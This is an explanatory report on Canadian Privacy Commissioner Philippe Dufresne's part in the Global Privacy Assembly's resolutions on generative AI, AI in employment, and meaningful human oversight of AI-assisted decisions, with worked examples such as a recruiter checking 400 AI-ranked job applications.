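# Philippe Dufresne and the Global Privacy Assembly's resolutions on generative AI

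## The Assembly, the Canadian commissioner and AI before October 2023

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA, or the Assembly) is the international body of data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that supervise how organisations handle personal data. Its members meet once a year and adopt resolutions, which set out shared positions and commitments but are not law. Philippe Dufresne has been Privacy Commissioner of Canada since June 2022 and heads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator. In October 2023 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in employment and another on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or other content after training on large datasets. The OPC co-sponsored both, and in September 2025 it led a third, on human oversight of decisions that involve AI.

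The effect of such texts depends on what the Assembly can do with the resolutions it adopts and on what the OPC can do in Canada, and neither body can order a company to change an AI system.

### From a conference to an assembly

The regulators first met in Bonn in 1979 and again in Ottawa in 1980. Of the first 20 conferences listed in the Global Privacy Assembly's *History of the Assembly*, 16 took place in Europe, three in Canada and one in Sydney. The gathering was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners until 2019, and in its first two decades it produced only occasional joint texts. The members agreed on a procedure for resolutions in Venice in 2000, set up an accreditation process in Paris in 2001 and accredited the first 51 authorities in Cardiff in 2002. The first five resolutions under the new procedure followed in Sydney in 2003, on subjects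 such as airline passenger data and radio-frequency tags.

The Assembly now has more than 130 members. In September 2025 it admitted the authorities of Singapore, Jamaica and Ecuador, among others, according to its *Accreditation Resolution* (2025). An authority qualifies if it is a public body with a legal basis, supervises privacy legislation as one of its main tasks, and has suitable powers and enough independence. International organisations such as the OECD attend as observers.

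A seven-member Executive Committee runs the Assembly between meetings. It consists of a Chair, four other elected members and the hosts of the previous and next conferences, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *The Assembly and Executive Committee*. Dufresne began a two-year term as Chair in September 2025. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada elected to lead international forum* (2025) that he is the first Canadian privacy commissioner to hold the post.

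### How a resolution comes about

The Global Privacy Assembly makes its decisions in the closed session of its annual meeting, which only members and observers may attend. Its *GPA Rules and Procedures* (2024) require the sponsor of a resolution, which can be a member or a working group, to submit the text at least eight weeks ahead so that the others can read it and propose amendments. The sponsor also needs at least four other authorities as co-sponsors, from different regions and legal traditions where possible. After a debate, the members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a majority of the votes cast decides, not counting abstentions. Any member can ask for dissenting votes to be recorded in the minutes and in the adopted text. These provisions date from 2018 or earlier, so they also governed the 2023 resolutions.

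Each country has one vote, however many members it has. Canada's OPC takes part in the Assembly's work alongside the privacy regulators of British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec. When a country has several members, the national authority normally casts the vote, and under the rules it should consult the others first.

Co-sponsorship is weak evidence of who did the work, because the rules define a co-sponsor as a member that supports a proposal, with no duty to draft anything. Even the required number of co-sponsors does not seem to be strictly enforced. In October 2024 Mexico's authority sponsored a package of rule changes, including electronic voting on resolutions. The published Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024) lists only three co-sponsors: the OPC and the authorities of Bulgaria and the United Kingdom.

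The Assembly's resolutions are not binding. No rule states this explicitly, but it follows from how the members have set up the Assembly. They have not given it legal status and see "no compelling need in the short-term" to do so. The members are regulators who apply their own countries' laws and cannot change those laws by voting at the Assembly. After a resolution is adopted, its sponsor must provide a contact point for a year to answer questions about implementation, but members are only "encouraged" to report what they have done at home. The rules contain no penalty for a member that does nothing. The members evidently recognise these limits. At their 2010 meeting in Jerusalem, they called for an intergovernmental conference to develop a binding international instrument on privacy, and that resolution remains in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*.

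The influence of the Assembly's resolutions is hard to measure. In *Global privacy commissioners adopt resolutions on AI*, a report from the 2025 meeting in Korea, Linkomies judged that they "bear much weight", although consensus on controversial matters is difficult among some 140 member authorities and economies. The Assembly has tried to follow up on what it adopts. For several years after the Montreux Declaration of 2005, which set out a programme for privacy as a universal right, the conference audited its progress towards the declaration's goals. The 2024 rule changes gave a sub-committee of the Executive Committee the job of working with the main sponsors so that members implement resolutions on time.

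The Assembly can also issue statements between annual meetings. The Executive Committee proposes a statement, the members comment, and each member then has 14 days to abstain or opt out. If more than 10 percent abstain or opt out, the statement cannot carry the Assembly's name, but the authorities that still want it may publish it as their own joint statement.

### Dufresne's office and its powers

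Dufresne was Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel of the House of Commons before he succeeded Daniel Therrien as Privacy Commissioner. Shortly before taking office, he told a Commons committee that new legislation should treat privacy as a "fundamental right", as MobileSyrup reported in *PM appoints Philippe Dufresne as new Privacy Commissioner*. Both houses approved his appointment unanimously. His seven-year term began on 27 June 2022, according to the government announcement, CNW's *Prime Minister congratulates Philippe Dufresne on his appointment as Privacy Commissioner* (2022), so it ends in June 2029.

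The OPC has existed since 1983 and oversees compliance with two laws. The Privacy Act covers federal government institutions. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers private organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity, so it is the more relevant law for most AI companies.

Under PIPEDA the commissioner can investigate complaints and carry out audits. He can compel an organisation to produce records, and he can enter its premises (though not a home) to examine records and talk to the people there, according to *Bill C-36* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's statement on how a pending reform fits with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. But he can only recommend changes, not issue a binding order or impose a fine. *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for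 organizations*, by the law firm MLT Aikins, describes this gap as the biggest difference between the present law and the proposed one. If a company rejects the recommendations, the commissioner's remaining option is to go to court.

The government has tried for years to change this. Two earlier reform bills, C-11 and C-27, died before Parliament passed them. On 15 June 2026 the government introduced a third, Bill C-36, which would replace the private-sector part of PIPEDA with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to the Government of Canada's (2026) backgrounder, the regulator could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. The most serious offences would carry fines of up to 25 million dollars or 5 percent. The law firm Gowling WLG pointed out that the bill contains no separate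 AI statute, though it has provisions on automated decision-making.

The bill would move responsibility for private-sector privacy, along with the new powers, from Dufresne's office to a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission with its own privacy commissioner. The OPC would keep its oversight of government institutions. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne called the bill "a pivotal step" and welcomed its stronger enforcement powers. He noted the transfer but took no position on it, and promised to give Parliament his recommendations later.

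The old arrangement remains in place for now. The bill had only reached the start of second reading in late July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026), and it was still pending as Parliament prepared to return in September, as Rijo reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). On 23 November 2026, Dufresne told a parliamentary committee that he would develop guidance on how the current privacy law applies to surveillance pricing, the practice of setting a customer's price from personal data, according to Global News' *Canadians should be warned when targeted by surveillance pricing*. So when the OPC put its name to the Assembly's AI resolutions in 2023 and 2025, it could tell a company what to change, but then had to rely on the company to comply or take it to court.

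### The Assembly's earlier texts on AI

Before the members adopted a text on AI itself, they passed resolutions on profiling in 2013 and on big data in 2014, and spent whole days discussing topics such as robotics and artificial intelligence. In October 2018, in Brussels, they adopted the Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence. In it they endorsed six guiding principles as core values for preserving human rights as AI develops.

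The declaration's more lasting effect was probably the creation of a permanent Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence (the AI working group), which was to promote the declaration's principles among governments, standards bodies, companies, researchers and the designers and users of AI systems. The group started work in early 2019 under the French data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the institutions of the European Union. It agreed on a work programme that year and shared out the tasks in February 2020, but then had to narrow its plans because the pandemic gave the member authorities other work. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the group's report for that year, lists 38 member authorities besides the two chairs. Four are Canadian: the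 OPC and the regulators of British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec. The OPC, like a large share of the Assembly, therefore belonged to the group that prepared the 2023 resolutions.

At an online meeting in 2020, the Assembly adopted a Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence and its first resolution on facial recognition technology. In privacy regulation, accountability means that an organisation must take responsibility for how it handles personal data and be able to show that it follows the rules.

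Facial recognition came back in October 2022, when more than 120 authorities met in Istanbul. It was the first annual meeting of Dufresne's term. This time the members agreed on principles for the use of personal information in the technology, six in all, which Biometric Update summarised in *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*:

- The organisation needs a clear legal basis for using facial recognition.
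- It must establish that the use is reasonable, necessary and proportionate.
- It should assess the effects on human rights.
- The people and groups affected should be able to know about the use.
- There must be clear and effective accountability mechanisms.
- The use must respect the principles of data protection generally.

Most of this list would apply to almost any AI system that handles personal data. The second principle is the most demanding because it requires an organisation that wants to use the technology to justify doing so.

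Dufresne's published comments from those weeks concern a Canadian report, not the Istanbul text. A parliamentary committee had called for a moratorium on facial recognition by police and private companies unless the Privacy Commissioner approved the use. Dufresne welcomed the report, saying it confirmed "the pressing necessity" of appropriately regulating technologies such as facial recognition and AI. He supported the committee's call for legal limits on facial recognition and pointed to its proposals for stronger oversight and mandatory privacy impact assessments (written studies of how a project will affect people's privacy). The views he expressed in Canada overlap with the Assembly's principles, but they are not evidence that he shaped the resolution.

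By then the AI working group had turned to the workplace. Between April and June 2022 the British authority, with its German federal and Italian counterparts, surveyed the Assembly's members on AI in employment. The OPC was not one of the three authorities that ran the survey. Many respondents saw the greatest risks in hiring and in the monitoring of staff. They worried about bias, missing legal grounds, a lack of transparency and a lack of meaningful human intervention. Canada took up the last of these concerns in its own resolution three years later. Respondents disagreed more about remedies, with some wanting extensive regulation or bans on certain high-risk uses and others wanting guidance for employers. The results led the group to draft a resolution on AI in employment.

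The group took up generative AI later but acted on it more quickly. Its members were concerned that companies were releasing such systems to the public, often without any prior assessment. In the July 2023 report, they announced that they would put a resolution to the closed session that autumn.

On 21 June 2023, the data protection and privacy authorities of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, issued a joint statement on generative AI. Dufresne's office, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), was one of these authorities and was already investigating ChatGPT. The statement is the earliest dated text in *OPC leadership on AI and privacy*, the office's list of what it has issued with partners. The much larger Assembly took up generative AI four months later in Bermuda.

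## The two resolutions of October 2023: generative AI and AI in employment

The Assembly held its 45th annual meeting in Bermuda from 15 to 20 October 2023. About 330 people attended, including more than 120 representatives of members (Global Privacy Assembly, 2025). Companies and academics could join the open sessions early in the week, and the members then met alone from Wednesday to Friday. The agenda allowed 45 minutes for seven resolutions on Friday morning, so the members had probably settled most of the wording before they arrived.

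### Dufresne in Bermuda

Dufresne spoke on a panel about AI and emerging technologies on 16 October. The other panellists were Che Chang, the general counsel of OpenAI; Guido Scorza of the Italian data protection authority; and Halefom Abraha, a researcher at Oxford. Dufresne's office was investigating OpenAI at the time. The panel's questions included whether AI fits existing regulatory models and where those models fall short, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Bermuda's *Open Session* (2023).

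Two other regulators had already argued that day that existing law covers AI. Rebecca Slaughter of the US Federal Trade Commission said her agency would not delay its work while waiting for a federal privacy law. John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, pointed to a preliminary enforcement notice his office had issued to Snap over its AI chatbot, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Global DPA conference in Bermuda debates AI harms and regulation*.

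Dufresne's published case for collaboration was more general. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Annual meeting of global authorities puts spotlight on privacy protection and advancing* (2023), he said that "data exchanges do not stop at borders" and that regulators therefore have to work with their international partners. He saw both "tremendous opportunity in harnessing data" and serious risks, and wanted regulators to protect privacy as a fundamental right "while optimizing innovation". He made no specific demand of AI companies in these remarks.

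On the day of the panel he also signed a memorandum of understanding with John Henry Naga, the Philippine privacy commissioner. The two regulators agreed to exchange information about investigations, help each other with them and coordinate joint ones. PIPEDA already allowed the OPC to share information with foreign counterparts, so the memorandum mainly sets out a procedure. It applies to conduct that would break the privacy laws of both countries. Either side can refuse a request for nine reasons, including a lack of resources, and can withdraw on 30 days' notice. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding (Republic of the Philippines)* (2023) creates no binding obligations and does not mention AI, though the two offices could use it in an AI case.

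### The generative AI resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly's members gave two main reasons for adopting the *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). They shared the working group's concern about hasty public releases, and they objected that companies were collecting personal data indiscriminately from public sources without legal authority. Like Slaughter and Edwards, they held in the preamble that current privacy laws apply to these products even while governments write new laws on AI. They also welcomed the G7 regulators' June 2023 statement and recalled their own 2018 declaration.

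Most of the resolution concerns three groups: developers, who build a system; providers, who put it on the market; and deployers, who use it in their own operations. The members endorsed nine existing data protection principles for all three:

1. **Lawful basis:** there must be a legal ground for processing personal data.
2. **Purpose:** organisations may use the data only for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes, and within what people can reasonably expect.
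3. **Minimisation:** they should collect and keep no more personal data than those purposes require.
4. **Accuracy:** they should use reliable and representative data, filter out false information and avoid unsupported claims about accuracy.
5. **Transparency:** they should explain how and why personal data went into training, and tell people when a system helps to make a decision about them.
6. **Security:** they must guard against attacks such as model inversion, in which an attacker extracts personal data from a trained model.
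7. **Privacy by design and default:** they should assess the effects on privacy at every stage, and again after any major change in what the system can do.
8. **Individual rights:** people should be able to see, correct and erase their data and to refuse automated decisions with significant effects, where the law gives them these rights.
9. **Accountability:** organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the law.

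None of these principles was new in 2023. The resolution is demanding where the members worked out how they apply to a system that learns from very large amounts of text and images.

A developer needs a legal basis even for processing personal data that anyone can read online. Where national law requires organisations to identify that basis, they must do so at the outset, and separately for collecting the data, training and testing the system, handling what users type into it, and generating content. A company with a legal basis for processing its users' questions therefore cannot use it to justify having copied a stranger's blog.

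Developers must also establish that a system is "both legal and safe" before they launch it. This puts the burden of proof on the company rather than on a regulator investigating after the launch. But the members did not define "safe", set a test for it or say who should receive the proof. In practice, developers would judge their own systems unless national law is stricter.

Developers may train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after carrying out an impact assessment. The members set these conditions because a system could later reproduce the information in its output. The first condition is less strict the more broadly a developer may describe the system's purpose. If the purpose is to answer questions about anything, including people, almost any personal data could seem necessary. The requirement of a "specific" purpose counts against such a broad description,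 but the members did not say how specific a general-purpose chatbot's purpose has to be.

The generative AI resolution includes external audits under accountability. It says developers, providers and deployers should let outsiders assess how a model works, test its output for errors and bias, and recommend remedies. Before the system goes on the market, they should also document the data they used to train it. The Assembly's members wrote "should" for audits but "must" for the conditions on training data, probably because of how much support each demand already has in national laws.

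Some duties fall on organisations that may be unable to fulfil them. Deployers, for instance, must be open about how personal data entered the training process, but a shop that rents a chatbot from a large AI company can only pass on what that company discloses. The members partly dealt with this by requiring providers to inform deployers about privacy risks and asking everyone involved to document the sources of their datasets.

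The members also committed to applying and enforcing privacy law in the context of generative AI, collaborating on the subject, and sharing developments in their countries through the AI working group. They called on one another to coordinate enforcement, which is weaker than a joint undertaking because the resolution has no procedure for choosing a case or dividing the work. They were even more cautious about following up, agreeing only to "consider" an interim report in 2024 and further texts in 2025.

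### Example: a chatbot makes a false statement about a person

Suppose a company copies millions of public web pages and trains a chatbot on them. A user asks about Jane Roe, a dentist, and the chatbot falsely answers that a court convicted her of fraud.

Under the resolution, it is no defence that the pages were public. The company needed a lawful ground to copy the pages about Roe, to train on them, to handle the user's question and to generate the answer. Before training, it should have assessed the effects on people like her and established that the chatbot needed their personal data at all. It should also have recorded its sources and filtered out false or misleading material.

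These steps might not have prevented the answer. The members acknowledged that systems trained on good data still produce false information, known as hallucinations. They therefore also wanted companies to filter output, monitor systems after launch and adjust them to make their answers accurate. An outside auditor could test whether the chatbot invents criminal records for other people.

Roe's rights depend on where she lives. The company must let her see, correct or erase her data, but only "where provided by law". National law also determines whether there was a lawful ground for copying the pages, whether an invented sentence counts as inaccurate personal data, and what penalty the company faces. In Canada, the OPC could only recommend a remedy.

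The members also did not settle what would count as a correction. The company could block the answer with a filter, which would leave the model unchanged. It could also remove pages from its training data and retrain the model, which would cost far more and might achieve nothing if the chatbot had made up the conviction. A regulator applying the resolution to Roe's complaint would have to choose between these remedies.

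### The employment resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023) covers employment from recruitment to dismissal and includes gig workers. It grew out of the working group's 2022 survey, whose results are in an explanatory note to the resolution. Only 29 members replied, 20 of them in Europe and one in North America, so at most one Canadian authority seems to have replied, although four later co-sponsored the resolution.

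Eight respondents had published a position or guidance on AI and personal data at work. Eight also knew of an investigation or formal action in their jurisdiction, for example over food delivery companies or over voice and image analysis in video interviews. Asked to name the three most significant risks, 15 respondents chose a lack of transparency, 10 chose bias and discrimination, 9 chose a failure to consider whether AI was necessary and proportionate, and 8 chose a lack of meaningful human intervention. Nobody chose the option on broader human rights, which included freedom of association. The final text still gives trade unions a prominent place, so the drafters evidently drew on more than the survey.

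The members listed 13 considerations for organisations that develop or use AI in employment. One is that consent has limits as a legal basis when one side has much more power than the other. An applicant who needs a job can hardly refuse to let software score the interview, so an employer that relies on a signed consent form may have no valid legal basis. As with generative AI, the alternative basis has to come from national law.

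Employers should give workers and their unions detailed information before introducing a system that ranks candidates, assigns tasks or evaluates performance. People affected by an AI-assisted decision should be able to find out what data the employer holds about them, including what the system has inferred. They should also receive an explanation of the system's logic and consequences, in general and in their own case, so that they can make an informed complaint. The employer needs to understand the decision too, so it cannot buy a scoring tool and simply trust the vendor.

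Workers should also be able to obtain a "recorded, meaningful human review", state their point of view and contest the decision. A regulator or court could later use the record to check whether the reviewer did more than approve the machine's output. The members wanted employers to train reviewers to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and to monitor whether the training works.

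The strictest passage concerns software that infers emotions, such as to monitor staff mood. The members considered this, and any form of biometric categorisation, high risk and thought it "should in most cases be prohibited" in employment. Any exception would need safeguards, including tests of the method's validity. But this passage is in the preamble, not among the 13 considerations. It is best read as the members' view of what the law should be, since many of them could not impose such a ban themselves.

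The members promised less in the employment resolution than in the one on generative AI. They urged organisations to take the considerations into account, called on each other to help organisations do so, and resolved to update the survey "when appropriate". They affirmed the need to coordinate enforcement with each other and with labour and safety authorities, but only in the preamble.

### Canada's place in the sponsor lists

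The OPC supported both resolutions as a co-sponsor. The European Data Protection Supervisor was the only sponsor of the generative AI resolution, which had 19 co-sponsors. The British, German federal and Italian authorities sponsored the employment resolution, which had 12. Ontario's regulator also co-sponsored both resolutions, and those of Quebec and British Columbia co-sponsored the one on employment. Canadian authorities therefore made up a third of the co-sponsors on employment, more than any other country's. The rules require only four co-sponsors, so both resolutions would have had enough without the Canadian authorities.

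The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) likewise wrote in its announcement from Bermuda that it had "co-sponsored" the two AI resolutions. It used "sponsored" for a different text, on an award for privacy and human rights work, which came out of a working group that Dufresne's office chaired. The French authority, the CNIL, went further, reporting in *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023) that it took part in drafting both AI resolutions.

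Co-sponsorship was still a deliberate choice. The US Federal Trade Commission, like the OPC, belonged to the AI working group, but it put its name to neither resolution. The OPC may also have commented on drafts within the group, but the Global Privacy Assembly credited the OPC with no specific task in its 2023 report on the group.

### The Canadian principles of December 2023

On 7 December 2023, seven weeks after the Assembly met in Bermuda, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators issued their own principles for generative AI. Dufresne announced them at a symposium in Ottawa. In *Remarks at the Privacy and Generative AI Symposium 2023*, Dufresne (2023) compared the technology to early commercial aviation. Boeing introduced a mandatory preflight checklist after an incident in 1935, and he argued that such safeguards enable innovation because they give passengers a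 reason to trust the plane. He also cited the Assembly's resolution, saying that "we jointly urged" developers and providers to recognise data protection as a fundamental right.

The introduction to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* (2023) also cites the resolution, alongside two G7 statements, as evidence that authorities around the world recognise the risks. The regulators say the document is meant to help organisations apply Canadian privacy principles, and they do not present it as a way of implementing the resolution.

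Both documents have nine principles, and they largely agree. The Canadian regulators were more specific on several points but did not adopt the general duty to prove that a system is legal and safe before launch.

| Issue | Assembly's resolution | Canadian principles |
|---|---|---|
| Output about a person | Needs a legal basis | Counts as a new collection of personal information and needs legal authority |
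| Personal data in training | Only if the purpose requires it, and after an impact assessment | Only what is necessary, with anonymised or synthetic data where possible |
| False statements about a person | Filters, monitoring and adjustment; correction where the law provides for it | A possible "no-go zone"; organisations should develop ways to correct information in a model |
| Before launch | Developers must establish that the system is legal and safe | Impact assessments, and tests in which people try to misuse the system |
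| Audits | Organisations should allow external audits | Developers and providers should undertake independent audits, and are encouraged to let researchers and regulators test their systems |

The Canadian text would help Jane Roe more. Because the regulators treat the chatbot's answer as a collection of personal information, the company would need legal authority for the false sentence itself. The regulators also expected that generating and publishing false or defamatory information about someone might become a "no-go zone", a use that is inappropriate whatever the safeguards. They told organisations not to use a generative AI system's many potential purposes to justify collecting personal information indiscriminately. This addresses the main weakness in the Assembly's rule on training data.

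The Canadian principles are not binding either. The regulators wrote "should" throughout, but warned that existing law already requires many of the measures. They also said the document would not bind their investigations. Their investigation into ChatGPT was still open at the time.

Some passages are so similar that the two documents must have a common origin. In both, organisations should document "any modification, filtering or other curation practices" applied to their datasets, and auditors should "test outputs for inaccuracies and biases". The Canadian regulators could have taken these phrases from the resolution, which was adopted first.

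Another phrase may have passed from Canadian guidance into the generative AI resolution, in which the members warned against "unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment contrary to human rights law". The Canadian regulators used nearly the same words for one of their established no-go zones, and a footnote in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* cites OPC guidance on such zones from May 2018, more than five years before the Bermuda meeting. This hints that Canadian officials contributed wording to the resolution, though the drafters could also have found the phrase in an earlier joint text.

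## Canada leads on human oversight, 2024 to 2025

In Bermuda the members had agreed only to consider an interim report on generative AI for their 2024 meeting. The AI working group did produce one. It had hoped for a lead author and several contributors, but too few authorities could spare the staff. The French authority, the CNIL, and its Korean counterpart therefore relied on a survey of the group's members, asking among other things how they were implementing the 2023 resolution. Sixteen of about 40 authorities replied, including Canada's OPC and the regulators of Ontario and British Columbia.

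Only a few members had done any work specifically on generative AI, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024). The Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* is mostly a list of laws, guidance and investigations, and some of the guidance is older than the resolution. Hong Kong published its first AI guidance in 2021, Guernsey followed in May 2023, and Japan issued its notices on generative AI in June 2023. The clearest link to the resolution comes from Kenya's authority, which advises organisations to follow international standards on data protection, "notably the GPA resolution on Generative AI".

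The members had also called on one another to coordinate enforcement. Several were doing so by 2024, but through other groups. A network of Ibero-American regulators had opened a joint action on ChatGPT, European Union authorities had set up a task force on it, and the OPC was investigating it with three provincial regulators.

The OPC had more to report than most. Besides the ChatGPT investigation and the Canadian principles of December 2023, it had led the drafting of a paper on large language models for the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection in technology. It had also made AI a strategic priority for 2024 to 2027 and planned further documents, probably on how to apply established principles.

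### How the OPC took on human oversight

The working group depends on volunteers, and members offered to lead only two of the four items in its original plan for 2024 and 2025. The CNIL took on the generative AI report, and the OPC took on "human review of AI systems", with support from the Mexican and Italian authorities. Nobody offered to lead a comparison of how regulators audit AI systems or a study of discrimination in insurance. The group later added a fifth item, led by the employment resolution's three sponsors, on how members were implementing that resolution.

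By July 2025 the audit and insurance items still had no lead, and the group postponed both, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). The audit delay matters because the members had asked AI companies in 2023 to allow external audits, and two years later they had not yet compared their own ability to carry them out.

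Neither annual report explains why the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) chose human review. The choice didn't follow obviously from its other work in the Assembly, since the two resolutions the OPC highlighted after the 2024 meeting were about sharing personal information between countries.

The original task was to agree on what makes human review of an automated decision "meaningful" under data protection law, including what skills and information a reviewer needs. By July 2025 this had become a draft resolution on the wider subject of human oversight. The draft urged organisations to designate "only" overseers with the necessary competence and training. The final text omits "only", so an organisation could arguably follow it while also using some overseers who lack that competence or training.

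The members adopted the resolution in Seoul, where they met from 15 to 19 September 2025. Nearly 200 people attended the closed session each day, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026). The members adopted three resolutions in total, two on AI and one on digital education, compared with seven in 2023 and five in 2024. In *GPA 2025* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, saw this as a move from general statements on AI towards specific problems.

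Canada's role in the human oversight resolution is much easier to establish than its role in the 2023 resolutions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) led the work from 2024, was the only sponsor, and called Dufresne the "authoring sponsor". But the OPC submitted the text on behalf of the whole working group, whose members may have changed the draft. Thirteen authorities co-sponsored it, including those of France, Ireland, Korea, Ontario and British Columbia. The Mexican and Italian authorities had supported the early work but did not co-sponsor the resolution.

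Dufresne seems to have said little in public about the resolution at the time. He was elected Chair the same week, and *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on election as Chair* (Dufresne, 2025) set out three themes: the effects of technology on privacy, young people's privacy, and the free flow of data with trust. It did not mention AI or human oversight.

### What makes oversight meaningful

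The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) distinguishes human oversight from human review. Oversight covers the whole decision process. Review is the part of oversight in which someone re-examines a decision after it is made and the affected person can give their side. For example, a bank that lets rejected borrowers appeal to a loan officer offers review, but it lacks the rest of oversight if nobody there monitors how the software treats applicants before it rejects them.

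The distinction has legal consequences. Some privacy laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, give people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. A company might try to avoid such a law by having an employee click "approve". The members' answer is that a decision still counts as fully automated if the human oversight isn't sufficient and meaningful. A regulator who accepts this reading has to look at what the employee could actually do, and the members listed six considerations for judging that:

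- **Agency:** the overseer has real control over the decision and can use it without fear of repercussions. A whistle-blowing procedure may help.
- **Clarity of role:** the overseer knows whether the job is to assess a decision the system has made, to accept or change a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among many.
- **Knowledge and expertise:** the overseer understands both the subject of the decision and the system's limits, and knows about automation bias.
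- **Resources:** the overseer has enough time, a reasonable workload, usable information about the system's training and logic, and colleagues or experts to consult. Where appropriate, the overseer can also question the affected person.
- **Timing and effectiveness:** the overseer can step in before the decision does harm.
- **Evaluation and accountability:** the organisation judges overseers on how diligently they do the task, whatever the outcome, and remains responsible for the decision itself.

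The members wrote that "some or all" of these factors may affect whether oversight is meaningful. They set no minimum and didn't say whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Regulators can therefore adapt the list to different decisions, but a company can't use it to work out in advance whether it has done enough.

The members then suggested that organisations train overseers, before they start work, to recognise bias in the system and in themselves. The organisation should also tell overseers what knowledge to draw on, such as professional expertise or general life experience, and it can involve them in designing the process. The order in which a screen presents information matters because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one sees first. An overseer who sees the system's score before the file may never form an independent view. The organisation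 should also describe the planned oversight in its privacy impact assessment.

Once the system is running, overseers need a way to escalate difficult cases. The organisation may also design the system to flag and hold every decision above a certain level of risk until a person has intervened. Overseers should document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output. The records can reveal patterns of error in the system and bias that the overseers introduce. But if only rejections need an explanation, agreeing with the system is quicker, which could strengthen the automation bias that the members want to reduce. An organisation could avoid this by asking for a short reason either way.

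The most useful step is probably what the members call "secret shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives its overseers wrong decisions to see whether they notice. This tests whether oversight works, whereas most of the other measures show only that the organisation has created the conditions for good oversight. The organisation should also examine the decisions that overseers overturn and the errors they miss, since either could point to a fault in the system or in the oversight.

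Much of this develops the 2023 employment resolution, which did not explain what makes a human review meaningful or how an employer could tell whether training against automation bias works. The 2025 resolution explains both and applies to any decision that involves AI. It is less demanding in one respect, because the 2023 review clause included the possibility of requesting an independent audit, whereas organisations run the 2025 tests on themselves.

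Finally, the members resolved to do four things:

1. Promote a common understanding of meaningful human oversight, based on these considerations among others.
2. Urge organisations to designate competent, trained and properly resourced overseers and to adopt suitable interfaces and interpretability tools, above all where decisions may significantly affect people's rights.
3. Share good practice through the AI working group and develop resources for data protection authorities.
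4. Continue to promote technologies and processes that make AI decisions easier to explain.

Only the third commits the members to produce something, and they set no deadline for it. None of the four concerns enforcement.

### Example: 400 applications in one day

Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 400 job applications and recommend which ones to reject. A recruiter who must check all 400 in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks.

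The clearest failure is in resources. In 72 seconds she would have to read a CV, compare it with the software's reasons and record her decision, with no time to consult a colleague or ask an applicant to explain a gap in employment. The time limit also restricts her role. Her employer may have told her to treat the ranking as one input among many, but at that speed she can do little more than accept it or correct the occasional obvious mistake.

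Her expertise matters less when she has no time to use it. She may know that the software undervalues foreign qualifications, but she still needs time to find the applicants affected. She lacks agency if she needs a manager's permission to move someone up the list, or if she gets into trouble for finishing late. The timing is acceptable if rejections go out after her check, which rules out software that sends them automatically as it ranks. The employer should evaluate her on the care she takes rather than on whether she meets a target of 400 a day.

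The employer could satisfy most of the six considerations on paper and still have oversight that hardly affects the result. To fix this, the employer would have to give the recruiter more time, hire more recruiters or change the task, because better training wouldn't solve the problem.

When decisions are too numerous or too fast to check individually, the members suggested alternatives such as analysing a sample. If the recruiter checks 40 applications chosen at random, she has 12 minutes for each. If the software has wrongly assessed 20 of the 400 applicants, her sample will contain two of them on average, with about a 12 percent chance of containing none. If she finds two, she has good reason to suspect a wider problem and can have the ranking stopped. But the other 18 will still lose out unless the employer also checks the remaining files.

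Sampling therefore checks the system but does little for an applicant outside the sample. The members didn't say whether the 360 unreviewed decisions would count as fully automated. If they do, the employer could follow the members' suggestion and still breach the law in countries that restrict such decisions. The safest course would be to combine the sample with individual checks of borderline cases and a review for any applicant who asks for one.

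The employer could also use secret shopping to test whether the original arrangement works. It might add ten fictitious applications from well-qualified people, each with a recommendation to reject. If the recruiter approves eight of the ten rejections, the employer knows that her signature on the other 400 means very little. It should treat this as a failure of the process, not of the recruiter, since nobody could be expected to do much better in 72 seconds.

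### The limits of oversight

The members acknowledged that human oversight can't adequately remedy a system that is badly designed, misapplied or otherwise fundamentally flawed. An organisation must first decide whether AI is appropriate for the task, and then whether the system it has chosen will be effective. If the recruitment software scores applicants on something unrelated to the job, a diligent recruiter can correct individual results, but the employer should stop using the software.

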